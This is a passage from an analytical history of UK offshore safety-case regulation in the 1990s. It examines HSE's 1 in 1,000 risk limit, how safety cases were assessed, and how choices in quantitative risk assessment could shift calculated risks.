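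Even allowing for this, HSE's limit probably didn't determine the design. A team that only wanted to meet 1 in 1,000 could have stopped much earlier. Cheap improvements were available, BP looked for them at the right time, and ALARP gave it a legal reason to adopt them.

The limit had more influence when a design was close to it. When Crawley and colleagues connected three new remote fields to their fictitious 1995-style platform, the extra pipelines raised its TRIF from 0.81 to 1.1 in 1,000. The consultants treated this as a "flag" that the design needed attention rather than as proof that the risk was intolerable, because they understood HSE's figure as an order of magnitude and their own method was fairly coarse. Subsea isolation valves on the new pipelines reduced the TRIF to 0.82 in 1,000, and moving the risers to a separate platform reduced it to 0.80. The limit prompted changes that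 reduced the risk, but the consultants had read it loosely enough that a company could also have argued for leaving the design alone.

### Why companies agreed on 1 in 1,000

The shared upper limit most likely came from HSE's publications. HSE had published its limits for workers and the public, and its broadly acceptable level, before the first safety cases were due. Lewis listed the same three figures as international norms in 2007 and traced the worker limit to HSE. Companies that set limits independently, using their own accident records, would have been unlikely to arrive at all three figures.

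Limits for large accidents offer a rough comparison, because HSE gave companies much less to copy here. Stanley and colleagues note that HSE's main guide to decisions about risk, published in 2001, gave only one figure: an accident that kills 50 or more people should not happen more than once in 5,000 years. Six years later, the operators' limits in Lewis's sample still varied widely, as one would expect if companies agreed mainly where HSE had published a number. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the sample was international and limits of this kind are harder to draw and interpret.

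Companies had a reason to use HSE's figure because they needed HSE to accept their safety cases. An existing installation could not continue operating after 30 November 1995 without an accepted safety case, and a company that proposed a weaker limit would have had to defend it to HSE before then. HSE has had a similar influence onshore, where Stanley and colleagues report that sites with their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's. But the need for acceptance can't explain why companies outside Britain used the same limit. It also explains only why companies avoided weaker limits, since HSE would probably not have rejected a safety case for having a stricter one.

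Consultants probably helped to spread the figure. Spouge (1999), in *A Guide To Quantitative Risk Assessment for Offshore Installations*, described the pool of expertise as "very small". The guide also shows how closely the experts were connected. Four oil companies and four regulators, including HSE, sponsored it. Its main contractor, DNV Technica, became part of the organisation that later wrote HSE's marine risk guide. BP planned to use four consultancies at once during an industry-wide shortage of experts, which would also have spread ideas between companies.

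However, consultants seem more likely to have passed on a limit that HSE had already supplied than to have been the main cause of the similarity between companies' limits. If they had been the main cause, their methods would probably have converged at least as much as the limits did. Some inputs did converge, as Brighton and colleagues found that the usual probabilities of immediate ignition came from two main sources. But they also found significant variations in companies' overall approaches, and Spouge called risk assessment largely a "do-it-yourself activity".

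Companies may have been content with the limit of 1 in 1,000 because their platforms had similar risks. Offshore platforms put hydrocarbons, machinery and living quarters in a very small space, and their crews stay on board between shifts. In 1992 Mansfield's *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* estimated that offshore workers were exposed to the risks of their installation for about 4,000 hours a year, twice as long as workers onshore. Crawley and colleagues found that the proportion of fires and explosions that would impair the refuge was "remarkably consistent" across detailed risk assessments of similar installations. If most platforms had risks somewhat below 1 in 1,000, companies had little reason to object to that limit, and good reason to avoid a much stricter one that their older platforms might fail.

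This explanation is hard to test because the evidence consists of risk calculations. Brighton and colleagues warned that differences between platforms' results might reflect different methods, data and assumptions more than real differences in safety. Similar results could equally reflect shared data and assumptions.

Companies' agreement is therefore weak evidence that 1 in 1,000 was the right limit. Pape had hoped that the first safety cases might reveal a consensus worth developing, but HSE could learn little from a consensus on the upper limit, because companies were probably repeating its own figure. It could have learned more from their design targets and their limits for large accidents, where companies had to make more of the decisions themselves.

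## 1993 to 1999: how the regulator assessed and challenged safety cases

HSE had supplied a benchmark for the refuge but left most other criteria to the companies, so its main chance to challenge those criteria came when it assessed each safety case. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), companies submitted 216 cases for existing installations by the 30 November 1993 deadline. HSE had two years to decide on them all. Brighton and colleagues, who worked on the assessments, wrote that this strictly limited the resources for each one.

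### From submission to acceptance

HSE discussed the procedure with the trade associations for operators and rig owners, and signed a memorandum of understanding with them. Hudson (1994), in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, described from inside HSE how it worked:

1. The duty holder submits the case, and HSE checks that it contains enough information for a detailed assessment.
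2. Specialists assess their own topics, such as structures or fire and explosion, under a case manager.
3. An assessor with a serious concern raises it with the duty holder in a written "issue note". HSE never rejects a case without first giving the duty holder a chance to resolve the matter.
4. The case manager recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior managers in the Offshore Safety Division decide, and inform the duty holder and the workforce in writing.
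5. If they decide against acceptance, they explain why and invite the duty holder to discuss it. The duty holder can also ask HSE's statutory board to review the decision.

HSE ranked issue notes by severity. The duty holder had to resolve a level 1 issue before HSE could accept the case, while a level 2 issue might prevent acceptance. Assessors used level 3 to ask for information and level 4 to confirm progress.

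Brighton and colleagues explained that assessors checked whether the whole argument held together, from identifying the hazards to concluding that no further measures were reasonably practicable. Assessors did not recalculate every risk, but they tested the quality of the work in selected areas, for instance where risks were relatively high.

HSE and the industry chose 64 cases as "exemplars" for early assessment, so that every company would learn what HSE was looking for. HSE then asked each company to apply the lessons to its other cases before HSE assessed them in detail. An objection to one platform's criteria could therefore affect all of a company's cases without HSE having to raise it again.

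### What the issue notes changed

By 31 March 1995 HSE had accepted 89 of the 216 cases and rejected none. It was behind schedule, having completed 92 of a planned 118 assessments. It had issued 13 notes at level 1, one of which was still unresolved, and 575 at level 2, 42 of which were still unresolved.

These counts are a poor measure of how hard HSE challenged companies. Hudson wrote that assessors at first raised so many matters in issue notes that they created a "plethora of paperwork" and some confusion. HSE then told them to try a telephone call, letter or meeting first, and the number of notes fell significantly after May 1994. If a company gave way on a serious point during a meeting, there might be no note.

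HSE looked more closely at the notes for a limited number of cases. About 45% of these notes concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15% management systems. Only around 10% led to tangible safety improvements, which HSE defined as engineering changes and significant changes to management systems. Another 45% led the duty holder to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% led it only to supply more information. These responses improved HSE's understanding of an installation without changing much on it.

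HSE argued that the indirect effect might be at least as large, because companies that expected close scrutiny would make improvements before submitting their cases. Shell's spending gives this some support. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994) reported that Shell, in preparing its 29 safety cases, had identified remedial work costing an average of about £20 million per installation, or around £580 million in total. HSE's examples of major changes resulting from its own assessments cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. However, Shell might have done much of this work after Piper Alpha anyway, so we can't tell from its spending how much was due to the prospect of HSE's scrutiny.

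Some early cases needed challenging. Hudson described analyses in which the risk of the refuge failing was not ALARP, which the company tried to justify by saying that people could use breathing apparatus after a major fire. Some duty holders had taken the requirement for "suitable and sufficient" QRA to mean they needed none. Companies also differed widely in how much heat, blast pressure or smoke they assumed would kill someone, which affects every calculation of individual risk.

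### Two challenges to the criteria

HSE listed 12 examples of major changes that duty holders had made or promised because of its assessments. Most involved equipment, such as mooring lines or emergency power supplies, but two directly concerned the criteria for judging risk.

One was a semi-submersible drilling rig whose owner had not shown that the risks to people on board were tolerable. HSE also objected to a lack of commitment to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. HSE's record of no rejections therefore leaves out at least one case that it was apparently unwilling to accept as it stood. HSE gave no figure for the rig's risk, so it is unclear whether the risk exceeded a numerical limit or the owner had just argued its case poorly. The owner could presumably still have offered the rig in other countries.

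In the other example, HSE questioned how the operator of a fixed oil and gas platform had justified its upper boundary for ALARP. The operator brought safety upgrades forward by up to a year, including fire protection for parts of the structure. HSE did not list any change to the boundary itself. Suppose the platform's individual risk was 1.2 in 1,000 a year and the upgrades halved it. Finishing them a year early would spare each worker a one-time risk of 0.6 in 1,000, but the company could still use the same boundary for its next platform.

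Challenging the risk calculation could matter as much as challenging the risk limit. HSE found fundamental flaws in how the owner of a jack-up rig (a mobile rig that stands on the seabed) had applied QRA, and the owner did substantial further analysis. Brighton and colleagues wrote that discussions with some operators had led to reworked analyses and significant changes in the predicted risks.

HSE decided the remaining cases much faster. *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reported that HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations by 30 November 1995 and refused none. HSE must have accepted about 136 of them in the last eight months, or 17 a month, compared with four a month from when the Regulations came into force until then. This does not prove that HSE lowered its standards, because the exemplars should have made later cases easier to assess, and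 Hudson had noted in 1994 that many cases were waiting for answers on only one or two topics. But refusing a case at the deadline would have shut an installation down, and HSE must have been reluctant to do that over something the company was promising to fix.

Baily, who worked on the assessments at HSE, wrote that HSE had accepted many cases only because the companies had committed to major improvement programmes. Some of these programmes were meant to improve the analysis as well as the equipment, so HSE had accepted those cases before the companies finished working out the risks.

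By August 1996 companies were reconsidering some of the measures they had thought worthwhile for ALARP. Baily attributed this to market conditions, new approaches and an industry cost-reduction programme. A company can legitimately replace a promised measure with a cheaper one that works equally well, and HSE's inspectors were assessing the companies' arguments for doing so. HSE could still take action against a company that failed to comply with its accepted case, but it had less leverage than before because it could no longer withhold the initial acceptance.

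HSE rarely used its formal enforcement powers as a result of assessing a safety case. By the end of March 1995 it had done so for one installation, serving a notice requiring improvements. Hansard (1995) recorded 56 improvement notices and eight prohibition notices offshore over the previous two years, so HSE was willing to use these powers in other circumstances.

HSE could also accept a case without checking it against the platform. Hudson described an accepted case that had relied on the original drawings to show how the pressure from an explosion would escape. The company had since modified the platform and installed new plant, which cast doubt on the case's conclusions about risk.

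### Thirteen installations before and after

HSE also wanted to know how much the new regime was reducing risk. It found 13 safety cases with enough information to compare individual risk before and after the planned work. The table arranges the cases by initial risk. The last two columns multiply each risk by twice the number of people on board, to allow for the crew on leave.

| Installation and start-up year | People on board | Risk before, per 1,000 a year | Risk after, per 1,000 a year | Expected deaths a year before | Expected deaths a year after |
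|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally unattended, 1990 | 7 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Steel platform, 1978 | 155 | 3.9 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Concrete platform, 1970 | 183 | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Steel platform, 1978 | 214 | 2.2 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Normally unattended, 1989 | 11 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Steel platform, 1993 | 146 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Complex, 1980 | 28 | 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
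| Semi-submersible, 1981 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Complex, 1972 | 43 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Complex, 1968 | 43 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Tension leg platform, 1981 | 77 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Normally unattended, 1990 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Floating production unit, 1981 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **1,127** | | | **3.96** | **1.12** |

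Seven installations began with risks above 1 in 1,000 a year, and an eighth was exactly at that level. HSE's principle was that a company must reduce such a risk or stop, but it did not specify how quickly. The transitional rules allowed existing installations to keep operating while their owners planned and made improvements. In these cases, the limit seems to have worked more as a reason to start an improvement programme than as a point at which operations had to stop.

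The steel platform that started up in 1993 is perhaps the most surprising, because HSE thought its design had probably begun after Piper Alpha and proceeded alongside the new rules, yet its initial risk was 1.1 in 1,000. Even after the planned work, the risk was 0.44 in 1,000, above the 0.1 to 0.3 in 1,000 that Lewis later gave as companies' typical design targets.

HSE reported 4 expected deaths a year before the work and 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of about 70%. Multiplying the risks by twice the number on board reproduces the first total but gives 1.12 for the second, a difference too large to be due to rounding. The gap of 0.07 equals the contribution of the unattended platform at the top of the table, so HSE may have counted that platform twice. Any error hardly affects the percentage.

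A more important uncertainty is whose risk the figures measure. HSE calculated expected deaths as if each figure were the risk to an actual worker, who would typically spend about half the year offshore. But a footnote defines individual risk as the risk to someone who is *continuously* exposed. If the footnote is right, expected deaths should be about 2 a year before the work and 0.6 afterwards, and someone who is offshore for half the year has half the risk in the table. Three of the older large platforms, with 552 people on board between them, would still have begun above 1 in 1,000.

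The footnote makes an even greater difference for the unattended platform that stayed at 5.2 in 1,000. If this was the risk to an actual worker, it was more than five times the upper limit, and the planned work did not reduce it. If it was the risk to someone who never left the platform, a worker who spent a tenth of the year there would have a risk of only 0.52 in 1,000 from that platform. But workers may spend the rest of their time on similar platforms. Conoco, for example, used a shore-based crew to maintain five of its unattended platforms, according to Oil & Gas Journal. The company would need to add the risks from all five before comparing the total with a limit for individual workers.

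HSE estimated that about 8% of the offshore workforce worked on these 13 installations. If the rest of the industry had had the same risks, the initial figures would imply about 50 deaths a year, which would equal the Piper Alpha death toll every three or four years. On the continuous-exposure reading, deaths would reach that toll about every seven years. Britain had had only one disaster on that scale since the oldest of these installations started up in 1968. So the sample was probably more dangerous than the industry as a whole, or the calculations were pessimistic, or both. HSE had asked companies to be pessimistic when in doubt.

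HSE argued that comparing risks before and after the work was still useful because many of the errors would cancel out. Some errors do cancel out. A model that doubles the frequency of every fire will double both totals and leave the percentage reduction unchanged. But if a company overestimates how well a new fire wall will work, only the risk after the work is wrong, and the improvement looks too large. The companies and their contractors had done all the calculations and had an interest in showing HSE that their planned work would be effective.

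The sample was also selective, because HSE could use only cases with suitable figures for both dates, and it had not formally tested whether the 13 installations were representative. Three older platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. Across the other ten installations, expected deaths fell by 54%, from 0.89 to 0.41 a year. That is still a large improvement and good evidence that companies' own analyses had identified worthwhile work, but it is much weaker evidence of how many deaths the work would prevent.

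HSE described the 70% predicted by the companies as a *potential* reduction once all the work was complete, and said that commercial pressures and other safety measures had probably contributed. Baily's article a year later omitted both qualifications. It said that HSE's evaluation had estimated that individual risk "had been reduced by about 70% through the safety case regime".

### The surveys and the 1999 evaluation

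HSE also commissioned researchers at Aberdeen University to survey managers and workers. In early 1995 they interviewed 78 managers from 21 duty holders and four contractors. Most supported the new regime, and they generally thought QRA was useful for ranking risks, finding unknown ones and planning maintenance. They disagreed about how much to rely on the results. Some doubted the value of calculating an overall PLL, and others had found it hard to accept QRA when it conflicted with their technical knowledge and experience.

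Managers at BP and Shell had already been wary of relying on the absolute results of quantitative risk assessment, the part of it they trusted least. Companies' criteria for individual risk depended on those results.

Whewell recalled that a single figure for "acceptable risk" made duty holders less willing to accept further improvements. Companies increasingly used QRA to argue that they did not need more safety measures, and many discussions with HSE became complex disputes between experts. Whewell was writing with hindsight, though. In 1994 Hudson was more optimistic, reporting that most duty holders used QRA for much more than the refuge and found that it helped them decide which risks to reduce first.

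The workers' survey received 1,102 responses. In it, 72% said that the requirement for every installation to have a safety case accepted by HSE made them more confident that risks were being managed or reduced. But almost a quarter thought that safety cases were instructions from HSE to make improvements, and more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote them. Some workers may have been more confident partly because they believed the regulator had set the standards, when the companies had written most of them.

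Workers who spoke to independent researchers were more critical. Whyte, Tombs and Smith (1995), in *Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"*, interviewed a small group for a pilot study. Many described managers "moving the goalposts" on the company's own standards when these threatened production or the company could save a lot of money. The safety case for one worker's installation specified how many support boats would be nearby. The operator proposed reducing the number, arguing that fewer boats would mean fewer collisions. The workers all objected because they wanted the boats for rescues, but the operator went ahead.

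Whyte and colleagues did not claim that the interviews were representative, but the example shows how a company could weaken a commitment while presenting the change as a reduction in risk. The operator may have been right about collisions. To judge the change as a whole, someone would have had to compare the collisions avoided with the number of people who might not be rescued because there were fewer boats.

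Two broader assessments in 1999 reached very different conclusions. Whyte's doctoral thesis, *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety* (1999), drew on interviews with workers, managers and HSE inspectors to argue that HSE had "systematically failed to prevent a gradual deterioration of the regulatory regime". It took an explicitly Marxist approach and gave particular weight to workers' experiences. HSE's own full evaluation was AUPEC's *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999). According to the summary in HSE's marine risk guide, it found no perceived gaps in how Britain had implemented Cullen's main objectives, and reported that people regarded the regime as among the best in the world. Both assessments could be partly right, because a regime can implement all of an inquiry's recommendations and still enforce them weakly.

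AUPEC was more critical of QRA. It reported complaints that the method was too mathematical and that there was too little agreement within the industry and HSE on how to use the results. The second complaint is more serious for the companies' criteria, because six years after the Regulations came into force, companies broadly shared an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, but they and the regulator had not agreed what should follow when a calculation came out above or below it.

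## Changes to the calculation while the limit stayed the same

A company whose calculated risk came out above 1 in 1,000 a year could change the platform or change the calculation. Changing the calculation was often legitimate. First estimates tend to be crude, and HSE had asked companies to be pessimistic when in doubt, so a more careful analysis might well give a lower figure. But recalculating was also much cheaper than building a fire wall, and someone who read only the final figure couldn't tell whether the company had changed the platform or just the calculation.

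### The inputs an analyst chooses

Suppose an analyst makes a quick estimate of TRIF, like those of Crawley and colleagues. The analyst chooses 0.05 leaks a year, a 0.1 chance of ignition and a 0.3 chance that the fire defeats the refuge. Multiplying these gives 1.5 in 1,000 a year, which is above HSE's benchmark. Another analyst chooses 0.04, 0.08 and 0.25 for the same platform. Each input is about a fifth lower, but the result is 0.8 in 1,000 a year, which meets the benchmark.

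It would be hard to object to any of these three changes. Brighton and colleagues estimated that leak frequency alone was uncertain by up to a factor of two, even when the analyst had counted every valve, flange and pump. Some companies did not make this count at first, and their predicted leak rates rose significantly when they did.

Analysts also decided which leaks to include. They usually represented all possible leaks by three or four hole sizes, and typically found that 90% of leaks were small, 9% medium and 1% large. Some safety cases covered only relatively large holes, such as those wider than 25 mm, and did not clearly justify leaving out smaller ones. Small leaks are much less dangerous than large ones, but much more common. If a platform has three leaks a year, 2.7 of them are small. If 1 in 1,000 of these ignites, and a tenth of the resulting fires spread far enough to defeat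 the refuge, small leaks add 2.7 in 10,000 a year to TRIF. Ignoring small holes would therefore lower the calculated TRIF by more than a quarter of the benchmark.

Past accident data also leave room for judgement. Owners of mobile drilling rigs generally argued that better equipment and well-control procedures had made explosions significantly less likely than the historical average suggested. In 1995 HSE's assessors still hoped that better reporting of leaks would eventually show whether this was true. Pape also pointed out that records of equipment failures reflect ordinary human error but may leave out rare, major violations of rules.

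The chance of ignition depends heavily on the size of the leak, so an analyst's choice of hole sizes also affects the ignition estimate. Gas that doesn't ignite immediately can build up and explode, and Brighton and colleagues thought that estimates of how often this happens inevitably involved some guesswork.

The analyst then has to estimate how strong an explosion would be and how much damage it would do. For BP's Andrew platform, the two models gave strengths of 0.5 bar and 3 bar. Safety cases also made "disturbingly divergent" assumptions about damage. Some assumed that damage to a module began at 0.3 bar and was almost complete at 0.6 bar, while others assumed no significant damage below 1 bar. At 0.8 bar, one analyst would assume that the module was wrecked and another that it was more or less intact.

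Some analysts used models in situations the models did not cover. For mobile rigs, they often estimated explosion pressures with a method valid only for light panels that open at less than 0.02 bar. Some applied it to bulkheads that would give way at 0.2 to 0.4 bar, at least ten times the method's limit. A heavy bulkhead may open too slowly to relieve the pressure, so the method could underestimate the force of the explosion.

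### When a refuge counts as impaired

Pape had said that HSE was considering guidance on the conditions that make a refuge fail. HSE later published *Indicative human vulnerability to the hazardous agents present offshore*, which gives its inspectors two kinds of threshold, the exposure that people can survive without losing their ability to escape and the exposure that kills. For half an hour's exposure to carbon monoxide, the first threshold is 500 parts per million (ppm), and about half of those exposed die at 1,900 ppm.

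The choice of threshold interacts with how leaky the analyst thinks the refuge is. If smoke surrounds a refuge, carbon monoxide inside reaches a critical concentration after a time

$$t = -\frac{1}{n}\ln\left(1-\frac{C_{\text{crit}}}{C_{\text{out}}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of air changes an hour, $C_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical concentration and $C_{\text{out}}$ is the concentration outside. This is a simplification, because the harm depends on the accumulated dose. With an invented outside concentration of 5,000 ppm, it gives these times:

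| Threshold for failure | 0.2 air changes an hour | 0.1 air changes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm (impairment) | 32 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 1,900 ppm (death of about half) | 2 hours 23 minutes | 4 hours 47 minutes |

If the refuge has to last an hour, the fire makes it fail only in the top left case. An analyst who halves the assumed leakage, or who counts only deaths, can drop the fire from TRIF. The required time matters just as much, since the refuge that lasts 63 minutes would fail if people needed 70 minutes to get away.

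A company can measure how leaky its refuge is, which leaves less to judgement. A later HSE research report describes how to calculate the time to impairment from pressure tests of the refuge, and HSE's *Temporary refuges on offshore installations* describes a similar model for heat.

Companies sometimes chose the stricter option. The operator in Melville and Dickens's paper considered its refuge to have failed at 50°C, whereas HSE's indicative limit for an hour's exposure is 75 to 80°C. It also required visibility of about 10 metres inside, where HSE suggests 3 metres.

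HSE's own advice also moved away from the pessimism it had hoped for in 1992. In its guidance on human vulnerability, HSE still told assessors to avoid optimistic values, but it recommended a "cautious best estimate" because pessimistic inputs could impose unreasonable costs. This is sensible advice for deciding how to spend money, but a company could follow it, replace its pessimistic inputs and report a lower risk for an unchanged platform.

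### Occupancy on normally unattended platforms

Multiplying TRIF by the fraction of the year that people were on board, while still quoting it "per year", could change the result much more. HSE's guidance for inspectors, circular SPC/Enforcement/172, described this practice on normally unattended platforms.

Suppose a platform's refuge would fail 4 times in 1,000 years, which is four times the benchmark. If people are on board for 10% of the year, multiplying by that fraction gives 0.004 × 0.1 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000 a year. The safety case reports this lower figure, and the platform appears to meet the benchmark with a failure rate less than half the limit. HSE warned that this adjustment could mask a TRIF in the intolerable region.

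The same multiplication is correct for individual risk, because a worker who is at home when the platform burns is not in danger. For a worker who spends a tenth of the year on this platform and has an even chance of dying if the refuge fails, the risk of death from refuge failure is 0.004 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2 in 10,000 a year, a fifth of the upper limit. TRIF, however, is meant to measure how well the refuge would protect people who needed it, so a fire that would fill the refuge with smoke counts whether or not anyone is inside.

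If the adjusted figure is compared with a benchmark for the refuge, a platform that people visit for 1% of the year could have a refuge that fails once every ten years and still pass. A company could reasonably reply that an empty refuge has nobody to protect, and that a low individual risk is what matters. It could openly argue on those grounds for judging such platforms by individual risk, but they don't justify comparing the adjusted figure with the refuge benchmark.

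The adjusted figure can also mislead when one crew looks after several platforms. If a crew spends a tenth of the year on each of five platforms like the one above, each safety case will report 4 refuge failures in 10,000 years, but the crew will be on board for a total of 20 in 10,000 years.

Even for a single platform, the adjusted figure may underestimate how often the refuge fails with people on board. It is based on the assumption that fires are equally likely at all times, but they may be more likely during visits, because crews come partly to open up and restart equipment. Piper Alpha's accident began with maintenance work. If half of the serious fires on the example platform started during visits, the refuge would fail with people on board twice in 1,000 years, five times as often as the adjusted figure implies.

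HSE told inspectors to ask for a review if a duty holder had adjusted for occupancy and the unadjusted figure was at or near 1 in 1,000. The duty holder would have to re-examine the calculation, the definition of the refuge, its structure and the approach to protecting it, then find and carry out improvements until the risk was ALARP.

HSE also allowed the duty holder to recalculate with less conservative assumptions, but it had to document and justify every change in the revised safety case and could not "merely re-calculate TRIF downwards with no justification". A duty holder might still get from 4 in 1,000 to below 1 in 1,000 partly by changing assumptions rather than reducing the risk, but an inspector could see what had changed and why.

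HSE's published copy of the circular, number 172, has no issue date, but if HSE numbered its circulars in order, it issued this one between 2009 and 2016. Circular 171, *Duty holder consultation with safety representatives in safety cases*, mentions a deadline of April 2009 in the past tense, and HSE's list of the series, *Semi permanent circulars*, dates the second version of circular 185 to October 2016. Circular 172 also refers to the 2005 Safety Case Regulations. Both 171 and 172 have an "updated" date of 9 December 2020, which is probably when HSE last edited its web pages.

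Circular 172 replaced circular 117, for which HSE gives no date either. The number suggests 117 came out before circular 158, which explains the 2005 Regulations, so it probably dates from the mid-2000s or earlier. HSE may have replaced it only to update the legal references, so the replacement isn't good evidence that companies had ignored an earlier warning. HSE was still calling 1 in 1,000 the generally accepted threshold even after it had removed the figure from its guidance to the Regulations.

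The circular shows that more than one company or consultant adjusted TRIF this way. HSE did not say how many platforms this affected or accuse anyone of doing it deliberately. A consultant could easily have made the mistake in good faith by copying a step from the calculation of individual risk. But the mistake always lowers the result, so a company with a TRIF near the limit had little incentive to find it.

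### Seven teams at one plant

It is hard to tell whether someone has steered a calculation, partly because honest analysts disagree so much. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on ASSURANCE, a European project in which seven teams, including one from HSE and one from Det Norske Veritas, assessed the same ammonia storage plant between 1998 and 2001. All the teams had the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff, and none of them needed to win a regulator's approval for the plant.

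Six teams estimated how often particular accidents would happen. The seventh counted how many independent failures would have to coincide. The six sets of estimates had these ranges:

| Accident | Lowest estimate a year | Highest estimate a year | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of the arm for unloading road tankers | 1.5 in 10 million | 3.7 in 1,000 | about 25,000 |
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 2 in 100 million | 4 in 10,000 | 20,000 |
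| Failure of the arm for unloading ships | 4.1 in a million | 5.8 in 1,000 | about 1,400 |
| Rupture of one of ten pressurised tanks | 5 in 10 million | 1.3 in 100,000 | 26 |

The teams had assumed different lengths of pipe, included different causes of failure and used different databases. Sometimes they took different numbers from the same database. They also disagreed about how long some equipment was in use each year. One team assumed that the 10-inch pipe operated for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it operated all year, which by itself changes the result by a factor of 438. Unlike the occupancy adjustment to TRIF, adjusting for time in use can be correct, because a pipe that is empty for most of the year can't release ammonia during that time.

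The project's closing summary gives a much narrower range for the same pipe, with the highest estimate only six times the lowest, presumably because the teams had by then adopted common engineering assumptions. If so, most of the original disagreement about the pipe came from what each team chose to count.

These differences also affected the overall results. The teams' estimates of the distance from the plant at which a person's risk would fall to 1 in 100,000 a year ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. An analyst's own error bars may be too narrow to show a problem of this size. Lauridsen and colleagues cited an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread between teams.

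Crawley and colleagues' comparison suggests that offshore analysts may have disagreed less. They shared more of their data and usually didn't have to model an ammonia cloud drifting over a town.

Accident records can't settle such disagreements either. A refuge with a true failure frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year has a 97% chance of lasting 30 years without failing. If the true frequency is 4 in 1,000, the chance is still 89%. An inspector can therefore learn very little from a clean record about which figure is right.

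Schofield (1998), in *Offshore QRA and the ALARP principle*, related the validity of QRA results to what analysts mean by probability. Most offshore assessments used the classical interpretation, in which a probability is the frequency of an event over many similar trials. Analysts rarely used the Bayesian interpretation, in which a probability is how strongly someone believes the event will happen, given the evidence. Schofield distinguished objective knowledge from subjective ignorance, and considered what role QRA could have alongside basic principles of engineering safety under a Bayesian interpretation.

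If one expert calculates a risk of 0.8 in 1,000 and another 1.5 in 1,000, at least one of them is wrong about the platform on the classical view. On the Bayesian view, both may be reporting their beliefs accurately, so the company is comparing the fixed limit with the judgement of an analyst it has chosen and paid.

### Suspicions of steering

In his account for the US Chemical Safety Board, Whewell wrote that any two experts could reach different conclusions from the same basic data, and that the results could therefore "be manipulated to achieve the desired outcome if required". ASSURANCE strongly supports his point about disagreement. He gave no example of a company that had manipulated its results.

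Whewell's view still deserves some weight, because he had run the division that assessed these calculations. But he was also explaining why HSE had decided to rely less on QRA, so he had reason to emphasise its faults. He complained more specifically that consultants' figures had become detached from the real world, because their inputs did not fully reflect conditions on individual installations. Such inputs could produce a convenient result even if nobody intended it.

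The direction of the errors is a rough test of whether they were honest, because honest mistakes should sometimes make the calculated risk too high and sometimes too low. The corrections that Brighton and colleagues described mostly raised it. Predicted leak rates rose when companies counted their equipment or checked predictions against experience, and predicted pressures rose when they used more detailed explosion models. This hints that the original calculations were optimistic. It is weak evidence, though, because HSE's assessors were looking for understated risks and had little reason to pursue a company that had overstated them.

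HSE also could not catch every convenient assumption. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* tells inspectors that "demonstrate" means "show" rather than "prove", and that accepting a case does not involve verifying the information in it. HSE regarded an intentionally misleading case as a serious contravention, but an analyst who chose the lower of two published ignition probabilities would not have misled anyone, and could have done the same for a dozen other inputs.

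It is also not possible to say whether calculated risks drifted downwards across the industry. To find out, someone would need successive safety cases for the same installations, and would have to recalculate the old risks with the new methods to separate the effect of better equipment from the effect of different assumptions. Most of the safety cases are confidential.

A safety case could also drift from the platform it described without any change to the figure. The accepted case for the modified platform, for example, still relied on the original drawings. Brighton and colleagues found that companies sometimes buried important assumptions in reference documents, such as how fast a shutdown system worked or whether vents would stay clear. This made HSE's assessors less confident that companies had a system for making sure those assumptions stayed true.

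### Low results as a reason to do nothing

Better evidence supports Whewell's complaint that companies used an "acceptable" figure to resist further safety measures. He thought QRA had almost become a "go, no go" test of whether an installation was safe.

Brighton and colleagues had already described one such argument in 1995. When the worst possible explosion was too powerful to protect against, some companies used a graph showing the likelihood of explosions of different strengths. They argued that weaker protection would cope with most explosions and that this made the risk ALARP. The argument can be reasonable, because a wall that withstands 0.5 bar may still be worth having when one that withstands 3 bar would cost too much. But the conclusion depends on the graph, and companies produced these graphs by methods that HSE's assessors found hard to compare.

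In law, a result below the limit did not excuse a company from reducing risk further. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance that HSE has since withdrawn, said that duty holders must implement every reasonably practicable option, and that HSE could not accept a less protective option just because it was significantly cheaper.

However, companies often used the same calculation to decide which safety improvements were reasonably practicable. Suppose a fire wall has a net cost of £2 million and would halve the deaths from one type of fire over 20 years. If that fire contributes 0.04 a year to PLL, the wall averts 0.4 expected deaths at £5 million each. A company that uses £6 million as its cut-off should build it. If the analyst assumes ignition is half as likely, the wall's calculated benefit falls to 0.2 deaths at £10 million each, and the company can reject it. An optimistic assumption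 can therefore get a platform under the limit and also make the improvements that would reduce its risk look too expensive.

### Using QRA to compare options

Neither Whewell nor Pape concluded that companies should stop using QRA. Whewell thought it was still very useful for comparing risks and choosing between options, despite its problems as an absolute measure. Pape had written in 1992 that its purpose was not simply to satisfy a target imposed from outside. He suggested using it, for example, to choose between automatic and human operation or to decide how often to maintain equipment.

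Pape also argued that QRA was not necessarily more uncertain than other forecasts that people accepted. He cited a book on oil exploration, which suggested that the winning bid for a concession was often double the next highest and perhaps 10 to 100 times the lowest. The comparison of uncertainty is fair, but the incentives differ. An oil company that overvalues a concession loses its own money, whereas if it underestimates the risk on a platform, much of the harm falls on the workers.

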